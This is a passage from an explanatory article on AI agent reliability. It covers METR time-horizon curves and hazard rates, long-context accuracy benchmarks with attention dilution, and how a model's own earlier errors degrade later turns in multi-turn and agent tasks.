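A lower κ means more success on tasks much longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones. Someone who wants a 100-hour project done and can recognise success would therefore prefer the lowest κ, but the highest would be better for doing thousands of six-minute jobs without checking them.

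Models have improved almost entirely through λ, while κ has hardly changed. Lowering the hazard by the same factor throughout a task lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same proportion. This explains why METR's first data showed almost the same doubling time at 50% success (212 days) and 80% success (213 days).

The human figure needs more caution than the others. METR's human data pool many people of differing skill, while each model has its own curve. Ord points out that a pooled curve falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard rate, because the weaker performers fail first. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says METR has generally played down its data on how often people succeed, but uses those data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people.

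By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Most of the difference would follow from the two values of κ. If the human curve stays fixed at 0.37 and a model's κ is 0.6, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the point where the curves cross by a factor of six. A small error in either κ would change that factor considerably, which makes the 1.9-month estimate unreliable.

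### Both models tested on GPT-5

METR measured a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to tdo. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32 × 137, or 44 minutes, from the 50% horizon. A Weibull curve with the typical κ of 0.6 predicts 21 minutes, which is much closer to the measured value. A κ of 0.67 would fit best.

Other pairs of horizons give less consistent results. In the table, the first pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is METR's original estimate, and the rest come from the fits covered in the previous section.

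| Agent and fit | 50% horizon | Reported 80% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | κ that matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later fit | 55 min | 20 min | 18 min | 8 min | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard fit | 719 min | 70 min | 231 min | 109 min | 0.49 |
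| Claude Opus 4.6, one slope for all models | 500 min | 95 min | 161 min | 76 min | 0.68 |

One of the two fits for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows a falling hazard and the other a rising one. A pair of horizons is weak evidence because METR takes both numbers from its own fitted curve, so errors in that curve carry over into κ. The case for a falling hazard depends on the full set of results for many models.

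Those results don't show that the Weibull curve is right either. When METR (2026) predicted results on tasks it had left out of the fit, the Weibull and METR's usual logistic curve did about equally well. The two curves differ most at very high success rates. Ord reports that in Hamilton's analysis, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

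GPT-5's estimated 99% horizon depends heavily on which of the three curves is fitted to its results. It would be about two minutes with a constant hazard, 29 seconds with a logistic curve through both reported horizons, and 14 seconds with a Weibull curve through the same two points.

### Settling into a task, or a mixture of tasks

The hazard rate might fall during a task because many failures come early, when the agent misreads the instructions or chooses a bad approach. The agent might also get better at noticing its own errors as it learns how a project works.

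METR's data can't establish how the hazard rate (the risk of failing at each moment) changes during a task, because METR records whether each attempt succeeded but not when it went wrong. The hazard rate is estimated by comparing tasks of different lengths. If an agent succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks, fitting a curve to those results attributes the difference to failures during the second hour. That is correct only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as risky as a whole one-hour task.

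A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, a possibility Ord raised in 2025, before Hamilton's analysis. Suppose an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and that its hazard rate never changes within a task. About 27% of its attempts fail in the first hour. Of those still going after eight hours, only 4.5% fail in the ninth, because almost all attempts at the hard tasks have already failed. The average hazard rate falls steeply even though the agent gets no more reliable during any one task.

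Tasks of the same length seem to vary a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 got the same result on every run for about two thirds of METR's tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long. If Ord's formula applied equally to each of these tasks, six runs would all agree on only 3% to 7% of them. The tasks therefore do not all share one constant hazard rate, whatever the shape of the average curve.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, which also fits a mixture better. If this reflected what happens inside a task, agents would almost stop failing after the second minute and start again after the thirtieth. More likely, METR's half-hour tasks happen to be easy for their length.

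Researchers disagree about how far the spread in difficulty lowers the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a separate difficulty for each task and calculated two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

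Two researchers who work with METR, Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry, replied that METR's simpler curve already averages over easy and hard tasks. Using his own version of such a model, Barry estimated 80% horizons for recent AI models that were about twice as long as METR's estimates. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That would exaggerate the spread in difficulty, so the 0.8-minute figure is probably much too low.

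Errors in the human times also lower κ directly, because agents seem surprisingly good at long tasks whose length METR has overestimated. In METR's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6, the 50% and 80% horizons imply a κ of about 0.5. After METR corrects for this noise, the horizons are 6 hours 49 minutes and 1 hour 14 minutes, which imply a κ of about 0.66. The correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that some of the apparent fall in hazard comes from measurement error.

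Variation in difficulty and errors in the human times are both well documented, but METR's data contain no direct evidence that agents become more reliable as a task goes on. The first two factors are therefore the better default explanation, although agents may also become more reliable to some extent.

Which explanation is right affects whether people should divide a long project among fresh sessions. If agents settle in, dividing it could sacrifice some reliability, because each session would go through the risky early stage again. If the curve reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks, dividing the project wouldn't reduce reliability in this way, and identifying the hard tasks in advance is more useful. On either explanation, an agent that is still on track after five hours is less likely to fail from that point than one that has just started, but users often can't tell whether it is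 still on track.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Testing on longer tasks would help establish the shape of the curve. At four times the 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts success on 6% of tasks, while a κ of 0.6 predicts 20%. With one attempt at each of 40 such tasks, that is two or three successes compared with eight.

The longer tasks in METR's November update may not show whether length itself lowers success, because the update also added work that calls for judgment. In one such task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. If long tasks also demand more judgment, a drop in success could come from the type of work instead of its length.

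Very short tasks would also help to estimate κ. Three hundred attempts at tasks a hundredth as long as the 50% horizon would produce about 2 failures if the hazard is constant and about 13 if κ is 0.6. Better data at either end of the curve would make the estimate of κ more precise, but it wouldn't be enough to distinguish a mixture from an agent that settles in, because both could have the same κ.

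To tell those apart, researchers need to know when attempts fail. They could read the transcripts and mark the first error from which the agent never recovered. If the agent is settling in, failures would cluster early across repeated runs of the same task. But the hardest part of a task may also come near the start, so researchers would have to compare many tasks or change the order of the parts where the work allows it.

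They could also join two unrelated tasks into one assignment. Suppose an agent completes each one separately 70% of the time. If nothing carries over from the first to the second, it should complete both 49% of the time. A higher rate would mean that work on the first task helps with the second, and a lower rate that it interferes. METR wouldn't count such a pair as one long task, but the test would measure the effect of length without changing the difficulty.

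The cleanest test uses a long chain of equally hard steps, such as adding one number after another to a running total. With no mix of easy and hard tasks, any change in the error rate along the chain must come from the agent or its growing context.

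## How accuracy changes as the context window fills

A model that answers a question correctly from a single page may get it wrong when the same page is one of a thousand in its context window. In 2025, researchers measured declines like this in leading models from several companies, often with inputs far shorter than the maximum the models accept. By late 2026, the best models had overcome the simpler forms of the problem, but they still made mistakes when they had to combine many facts.

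### How attention picks out relevant text

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text when it predicts the next token. For every token in the context, it computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would help at that point, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value contains the information itself. The model scores each earlier token by multiplying its key by the current token's query, number by number, and adding up the results. A higher score means that the key matches the query more closely.

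The model then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one:

share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and n is the number of tokens. The output is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. A large model repeats this in dozens of layers, each with many separate sets of queries and keys, called attention heads.

No token's share of attention is ever exactly zero, so many irrelevant tokens can together take most of it. For example, suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the relevant token gets about as much attention as 22,000 of the others combined.

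| Other tokens | Relevant token's share with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a 96% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 12.3 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.9 |

The relevant token's share falls from about 96% to about 2%, although its score never changes. For its share to stay at 96%, its lead has to grow by 2.3 points each time the text gets ten times longer.

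Passages that resemble the relevant one do far more damage than unrelated text. If the 1,000 other tokens include one with a lead of 9, the relevant token's share drops from 96% to 71%, because that distractor takes as much attention as about 8,100 irrelevant tokens. Longer inputs also tend to contain more distractors. For example, a lawyer's full archive may hold five drafts of a clause that appears only once in a single contract.

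Real models handle long inputs better than this calculation suggests, because some attention heads learn to score relevant tokens much higher than the rest, and later layers can strengthen a weak signal. Dilution therefore makes long inputs harder to use, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on accuracy.

### Position, training and skipped text

Accuracy can also depend on where a passage appears in the input. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, found that models answered best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. This may be because every later token can draw on the first tokens, while the last ones are closest to the question.

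This effect no longer appears in every model. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested sentences planted at 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026), two of the four models tested were nearly perfect at every position. But a third, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, still did worse when the facts were near the middle, where it answered only about half of the questions that required an inference.

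Another suspected cause is a lack of long training examples. Few documents run to a million tokens, and even fewer have a last page that depends on a detail from the first. Developers therefore do much of the training on shorter texts and extend the window later. Hong and colleagues, for example, used a method called YaRN to extend the windows of Alibaba's Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. So a model may accept long texts without having been trained on many of that length.

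Long inputs also require much more computation, because the number of query–key pairs grows with the square of the length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, while one of a million tokens has about 500 billion, for every head in every layer. To reduce the computation, some developers let certain layers use only the last few thousand tokens. Others compute a quick preliminary score and apply full attention only to the tokens that pass it. If this step skips the relevant passage, the layer can't use it. Skipping text can also help, since it removes irrelevant tokens from the sum. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects tokens this way and was one of the two steadiest models in Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's study.

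### Tests of increasing difficulty

In the simplest long-context test, a model must answer a question about one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). This tests whether the model can retrieve a fact from any point in its context window. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can succeed just by matching them. Hong and colleagues note that models' near-perfect scores on this test have led people to think long contexts are largely a solved problem.

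Hiding several sentences in the text tests whether the model can keep track of more than one fact. The software vendor CodingFleet compiled scores at a million tokens from various sources in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% with one hidden sentence and 74% with eight. If it had to find all eight and its misses were independent, a 96% chance on each would give 0.96^8, or 72%, close to its actual score. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 78% to 41%, but the same calculation would give only 14%. Either its misses tend to occur together or the test gives partial credit.

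Multiple needles are harder for a model to handle when they resemble one another. In the multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the third. The model has to keep track of the order of the requests, because matching words alone can't distinguish between them.

NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the needle. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A model can connect the two only if it knows that the museum is in Helsinki. Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs need such outside knowledge, so a model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the fact rather than because it didn't find the sentence.

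Tests such as GraphWalks require the model to trace links. The input is a list of connections between nodes with meaningless names. In the easier version, the model lists a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. In the harder version, breadth-first search (BFS), it starts from one node and follows the links outwards layer by layer, so missing an early link can make it miss the nodes beyond it. A longer input also means a larger graph with more links to follow, so a lower score at a million tokens doesn't show that length alone caused the errors.

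The hardest tests use real documents and require the model to combine facts from many places. Questions in AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis, 2025) require models to read about 100,000 tokens and reason across several documents. People find this kind of work hard too. On *LongBench v2*, an earlier long-document benchmark, human experts got 53.7% right with a limit of 15 minutes per question. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, got 57.7%.

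RULER, an influential 2024 benchmark, combined several of these demands in one set of artificial tasks. Its artificial text keeps models from answering from memory, but Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue that such text often lacks the coherence of ordinary writing.

### Longer inputs with the task unchanged

To measure the effect of length, Hong and colleagues changed only the amount of text around a fixed question and needle. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. The surrounding text came from essays by the investor Paul Graham or from scientific papers. For each combination of needle and text, they tested eight input lengths and placed the needle at 11 different positions. They set the temperature to zero where possible. The study took 194,480 model calls.

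For the essays, the question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The researchers wrote eight needles that answered it, some more directly than others. They measured how close each needle was to the question by cosine similarity, which compares vectors representing the two texts and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The values ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers.

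With short inputs, the stronger models did well even on the loosest matches. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for loose matches than for close ones. The models could answer these questions when the input was short, so the added text must have caused the loss.

The researchers then took a needle that models usually found easily and added distractors, such as a tip from a college professor instead of a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. A confident wrong answer is usually worse for the user because it is harder to notice.

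Accuracy also depends on what fills the context window. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier test, Latent List, in which a model has to work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the program with operations that cancel each other out lowered accuracy more than padding it with print statements. Models also found needles on an unrelated topic more easily than ones that blended in with the essays, but the needle's topic made little difference in the scientific papers. The researchers say two topics are too few to support a general rule.

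Chroma, the company behind *Context Rot*, makes retrieval software, which selects relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. It therefore benefits from evidence that long inputs are unreliable. However, it has published its code, and a study by other researchers supports the same conclusion.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) covers five open and closed models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, well within the lengths they were supposed to handle. A model may therefore quote the right passage and still reason incorrectly from it.

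Performance dropped by a similar amount when all the relevant evidence came immediately before the question, so a position in the middle of the text can't explain the decline. Dilution and a lack of long training examples remain possible causes.

The proposed remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence before it tries to solve the problem, which turns a long-context task into a short-context one. Accuracy still declined when the evidence was placed right before the question, so the recited text may help most if a scaffold passes it to the model in a new, short context.

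### Scattered facts and instructions not to guess

Many companies tell their models not to answer unless the information is in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested how this instruction affects models' answers in a long context. They inserted invented facts about the characters into *La Comédie humaine*, Balzac's series of novels (about two million tokens), so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each model then took 30-question quizzes that tested direct extraction, inference from the facts, and faithfulness (not making anything up).

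In the first experiment, all the facts were in one paragraph. The researchers gave each model 200 quizzes, one for each combination of ten input lengths, ten positions and two prompts (normal and strict). The strict prompt told the model to say so if the answer wasn't in the text. The table shows scores with the window full, first for the normal prompt and then for the strict one.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
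|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

The strict prompt made a large difference only for GPT-5 mini. The model made up fewer answers, which raised its faithfulness score by 17 points, but it also failed to give many answers that were in the text, which lowered its extraction score by 17. That may suit a company that wants to avoid false statements about its products, but not an auditor who needs to find every payment to a supplier.

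The size of a model's context window was a poor predictor of how well the model used it. Accuracy was steadiest in the model with the largest window, but the model with the smallest was nearly as steady, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less steady than both.

In the second experiment, the researchers always filled the window and spread ten facts through the text in nine patterns. Gemini and DeepSeek did well with all nine. With the normal prompt, GPT-5 mini extracted all ten facts when most were near the beginning and end, but none when they were clustered tightly around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili calculate that such a split would occur by chance only about once in 90,000 cases, and conclude that the failure is structural.

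That calculation treats the ten answers in a quiz as independent, but they all came from one reading of one text. If something went wrong in that run, all ten could have failed together. Showing that the failure is stable would require more runs with different facts.

The researchers also say that accuracy drops because the evidence is scattered, not because of where it is. But position better explains the results for GPT-5 mini, which did perfectly when the facts were at the edges and failed when they were in the middle. The researchers cite Claude Haiku 4.5 as a counterexample because it scored 20% or less on inference with facts at both ends, but that model was already weak at inference when all the facts were in one paragraph.

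The researchers shortened the novels by summarising them, so the shorter inputs were also denser, and the first experiment didn't vary length alone. All four models were cheaper or older than the best models of late 2026.

### Scores at 100,000 and one million tokens in late 2026

At around 100,000 tokens, the best models answer most questions correctly, even when they have to combine facts. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which uses documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot scores 88.7%, Step 5 Preview scores 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 86.3%. The test has only about 100 questions, so the margin of error is around six points either way, which is too wide to rank these three models reliably.

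Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its main index in October. On that index, which covers many kinds of work, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The ability to read 100,000 tokens evidently no longer distinguishes the leading models.

High scores on public questions may overstate how well models handle new ones. The top score on the data company Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)* leaderboard, which uses the 100 public questions, is 82.8%. On its *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended* leaderboard, which includes 89 questions written by Mercor, the top score is 74.4%. The new questions may be harder, but some developers may also have trained on the public ones.

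In another long-context test on medical records, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Sol at 98.9% for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra at 96.7%. The test measures completeness separately, so a model can score well on accuracy and still leave out something a doctor would need.

At a million tokens, the improvement during 2026 was much larger. The table combines CodingFleet's figures with scores from OpenAI and from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as reported by the website Agentpedia. The GraphWalks scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrongly included nodes.

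| Model | MRCR, eight similar requests | GraphWalks, parents | GraphWalks, BFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 72.0 | about 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 26.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 58.5 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 97.5 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | – | – |

OpenAI's two newest entries cover inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the ongoing problems with long contexts. The scores support his claim for telling similar passages apart, but like OpenAI's other published scores, they are its best results at any effort setting.

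Accuracy on long inputs doesn't always improve from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much on MRCR as Opus 4.6, a drop that CodingFleet attributes to calibration. A company that relies on long inputs should therefore test a newer model on them before switching.

The newest models are hard to compare because developers publish different tests. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports only ProgramBench and has no planted-sentence test. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1's rebuilt programs passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5.

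Some of these runs filled the million-token window, so the test is closer to real work than a search for planted sentences is. But Anthropic doesn't break the score down by length, so accuracy could have dropped in the longest runs without showing in the average.

The best models therefore mostly avoid the older failures. They can find a planted sentence almost anywhere in the context, tell eight similar requests apart and list direct links in a very large graph. Following links through several layers at a million tokens was still error-prone in June.

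Giving complete, correct answers about professional documents is harder still, even when the documents are fairly short. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on PDFs totaling 4,592 pages. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the evidence is spread across text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion that applies.

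In September, GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%. In late October, the best score was still 33%, from Muse Wonder Full. Answers could be mostly right despite these low scores, because the tasks have about 13 criteria each. If errors were independent, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass about a third of the tasks.

These documents average 46 pages, about 3% of the roughly 1,500 that fit into a million tokens, so a full window can't be the main reason for the failures. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models also take this test without tools, so they can't use software to search the document or check a sum. They probably fail because they have to find every relevant detail, interpret it correctly and leave nothing out.

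### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs a given task to a set standard. Researchers measure it by choosing a task and a minimum score, then lengthening the input until the model falls below that score. RULER helped popularise this approach in 2024 by showing that many models fell below a fixed passing score well before their advertised limits.

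A model's effective length can vary widely between tasks. If the minimum acceptable score is 90, Claude Mythos 5 can handle a million tokens when listing a node's parents. On breadth-first search, it scores 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, so its effective length is between the two. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 89% at a million tokens when finding eight planted sentences, but only 26.3% when telling eight similar requests apart.

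A model's effective context length also depends on the accuracy required. On MRCR, GPT-6 Astra's effective length is between 512,000 and a million tokens if the required average is 95%, but falls in the next lower range if it is 99%. The wording of the prompt can also change the result. In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's test, with a minimum of 85% for extraction, GPT-5 mini can use its full 272,000 tokens under the normal prompt but not under the strict one.

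No general rule converts an advertised context window into a usable one. A rule such as "reliable up to half the window" may be far too cautious for finding a name and far too optimistic for reconciling a set of accounts.

Averaging over positions, like averaging over tasks, can hide a weak spot. GPT-5 mini's extraction accuracy, for example, dropped to about 80% for facts exactly halfway through the text. For dependable work, users need to know the score at the worst position as well as the average.

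### Whether to fill a large window

Some researchers and developers think the content of the context window matters more than its size. Much of the evidence from 2025 supports them. The models Hong and colleagues tested answered the same questions better when there was less text around the answer, and distractors reduced accuracy more as the input grew. Removing irrelevant and misleading text should therefore improve accuracy without any change to the model.

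Selecting only the relevant text also saves money. TrustList's product listing *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Input costs $8 per million tokens, but the price doubles for the whole request if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. The input for a question with 900,000 tokens of documents costs $14.40, compared with 40 cents for the same question with a well-chosen 50,000 tokens. But if OpenAI still has the long text stored from an earlier request, the input for another question about it costs only about 72 cents.

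Choosing the right 50,000 tokens is difficult. Suppose a search tool finds each relevant passage 95% of the time, and a question depends on five passages. If its misses are independent, it finds all five only 77% of the time, and even a perfect model can't answer correctly without the missing evidence. A search based on the question alone could also easily miss a passage whose relevance becomes clear only after the model has read another one, such as an exclusion on page 40 that changes the meaning of a table on page 3.

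As models get better at using long inputs, there is less reason to leave text out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% on similar passages at close to a million tokens, so a good search tool could easily have improved its results. The same tool might remove more correct answers than it adds for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.3%. If a collection of documents fits in the window, the facts are simple to use and the cost is acceptable, it is now often safer to give one of the best models everything. For tasks that involve difficult reasoning, it still makes sense to have the model extract the evidence first and then work from that.

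When a project is too long for any context window, a person or a system has to choose what to keep. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work using its own notes. Its window holds one million tokens, so most of the earlier text must be gone from it by the end of such a task, and the result depends on what the notes and summaries preserve. Those notes can also carry the model's earlier mistakes forward.

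## How a model's own earlier output affects what it does next

An agent writes much of its own context as it works, whereas a model reviewing a contract for a lawyer has the full text from the start. Alongside tool results, the agent's context fills up with its own plans, notes and conclusions. If the agent wrongly concludes at step 20 that a delivery has arrived, that conclusion stays in its context, and the agent may base an order on it at step 30.

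An earlier error can spoil later work that depends on it, as when a wrong subtotal leads to a wrong total. It may also make new, unrelated errors more likely. Pre-training teaches a model to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. Researchers call this tendency self-conditioning.

### A running total over a hundred turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests for self-conditioning with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the researchers name a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

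A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the total should be 40 but the model has written 30, and the next number is 7, then 37 counts as correct. A wrong total therefore doesn't make later turns count as wrong, so a fall in accuracy per turn must have another cause.

The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without thinking first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. The best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% accuracy would have a 50% chance of getting through about 69.

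Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length had some effect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers added errors, though the history stayed the same length.

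Larger models were less affected by length. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But they were still prone to self-conditioning, and their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because larger models are better at learning from examples in their context, they may also be better at picking up a pattern of wrong answers.

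Asking these models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem, but training models with reinforcement learning to think before every answer did. Qwen3's thinking models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in the thinking that the researchers read.

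Thinking also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. Without writing out their reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could reliably add no more than six numbers when the researchers named many words at once. With thinking, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model can ignore its old answers more easily in this task than in most agent work, because every word named so far is still in the context and the model can always add up the numbers again. If an agent has edited forty files based on a wrong assumption, rethinking the problem at the next step won't undo those edits.

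Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, which an agent may also do because it doesn't know what else to try.

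### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details later, so a model's first answers may rest on guesses. To measure how much this matters, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered programming, database queries, tool use, arithmetic, summaries and table captions. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

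One of the arithmetic problems asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't yet been given the melting rate will probably answer three hours. Once it has that detail, it has to drop its answer and work out the correct one, five hours.

The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. On average, scores were 39% lower when the instruction came one piece at a time than when it came all at once. Models that got all the pieces in a single list kept 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop.

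Laban and colleagues split this loss into two parts. Aptitude, which measures how well the model does when things go well, is its 90th-percentile score over ten runs of the same instruction. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the piecemeal conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

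These figures can understate the loss of skill. When answers are marked either right or wrong, a model needs only two successes in ten runs to get a full aptitude score. If a model's success rate on every instruction fell from 95% to 30%, its aptitude would fall by only about 15%. The result shows that models could usually still solve the task in some conversations, but did much worse in a typical one.

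Laban and colleagues found several likely causes. Models proposed complete answers too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on those answers, which grew longer as the models patched them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between.

Another experiment with two models gives the clearest evidence that the earlier conversation itself harms performance. The table shows average scores on four of the six tasks.

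| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model would get with the single list. The main difference is the conversation before it, which includes the model's own wrong answers. That conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o mini's by 18.

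Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received complete instructions. When it received the instructions piecemeal over a conversation, unreliability stayed at around 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A small difference in one early reply can change every message after it.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking prevents self-conditioning, but that finding came from a running-total task, which leaves nothing to interpret. When a user gives instructions piecemeal, the model's early answer contains guesses about what the user wants, which the model can later treat as things the user asked for. The reasoning models' answers were 33% longer on average, and longer answers tend to contain more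 guesses.

The simulated users also differed from real ones in that they never lost patience or changed their minds, and always supplied all the necessary information in the end. Laban and colleagues therefore think that real conversations probably go worse. But a real user who sees a wrong answer will often say what is wrong with it.

### Breakdowns in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents over much longer periods. Each agent starts with $500 and has to run a simulated vending machine, which costs $2 a day. The agent emails suppliers, orders stock, fills the machine and sets prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses around 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looks up.

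No part of the job is difficult on its own, but results varied greatly between runs. The table shows the average and worst net worth over five runs. One person also did the task once.

| | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

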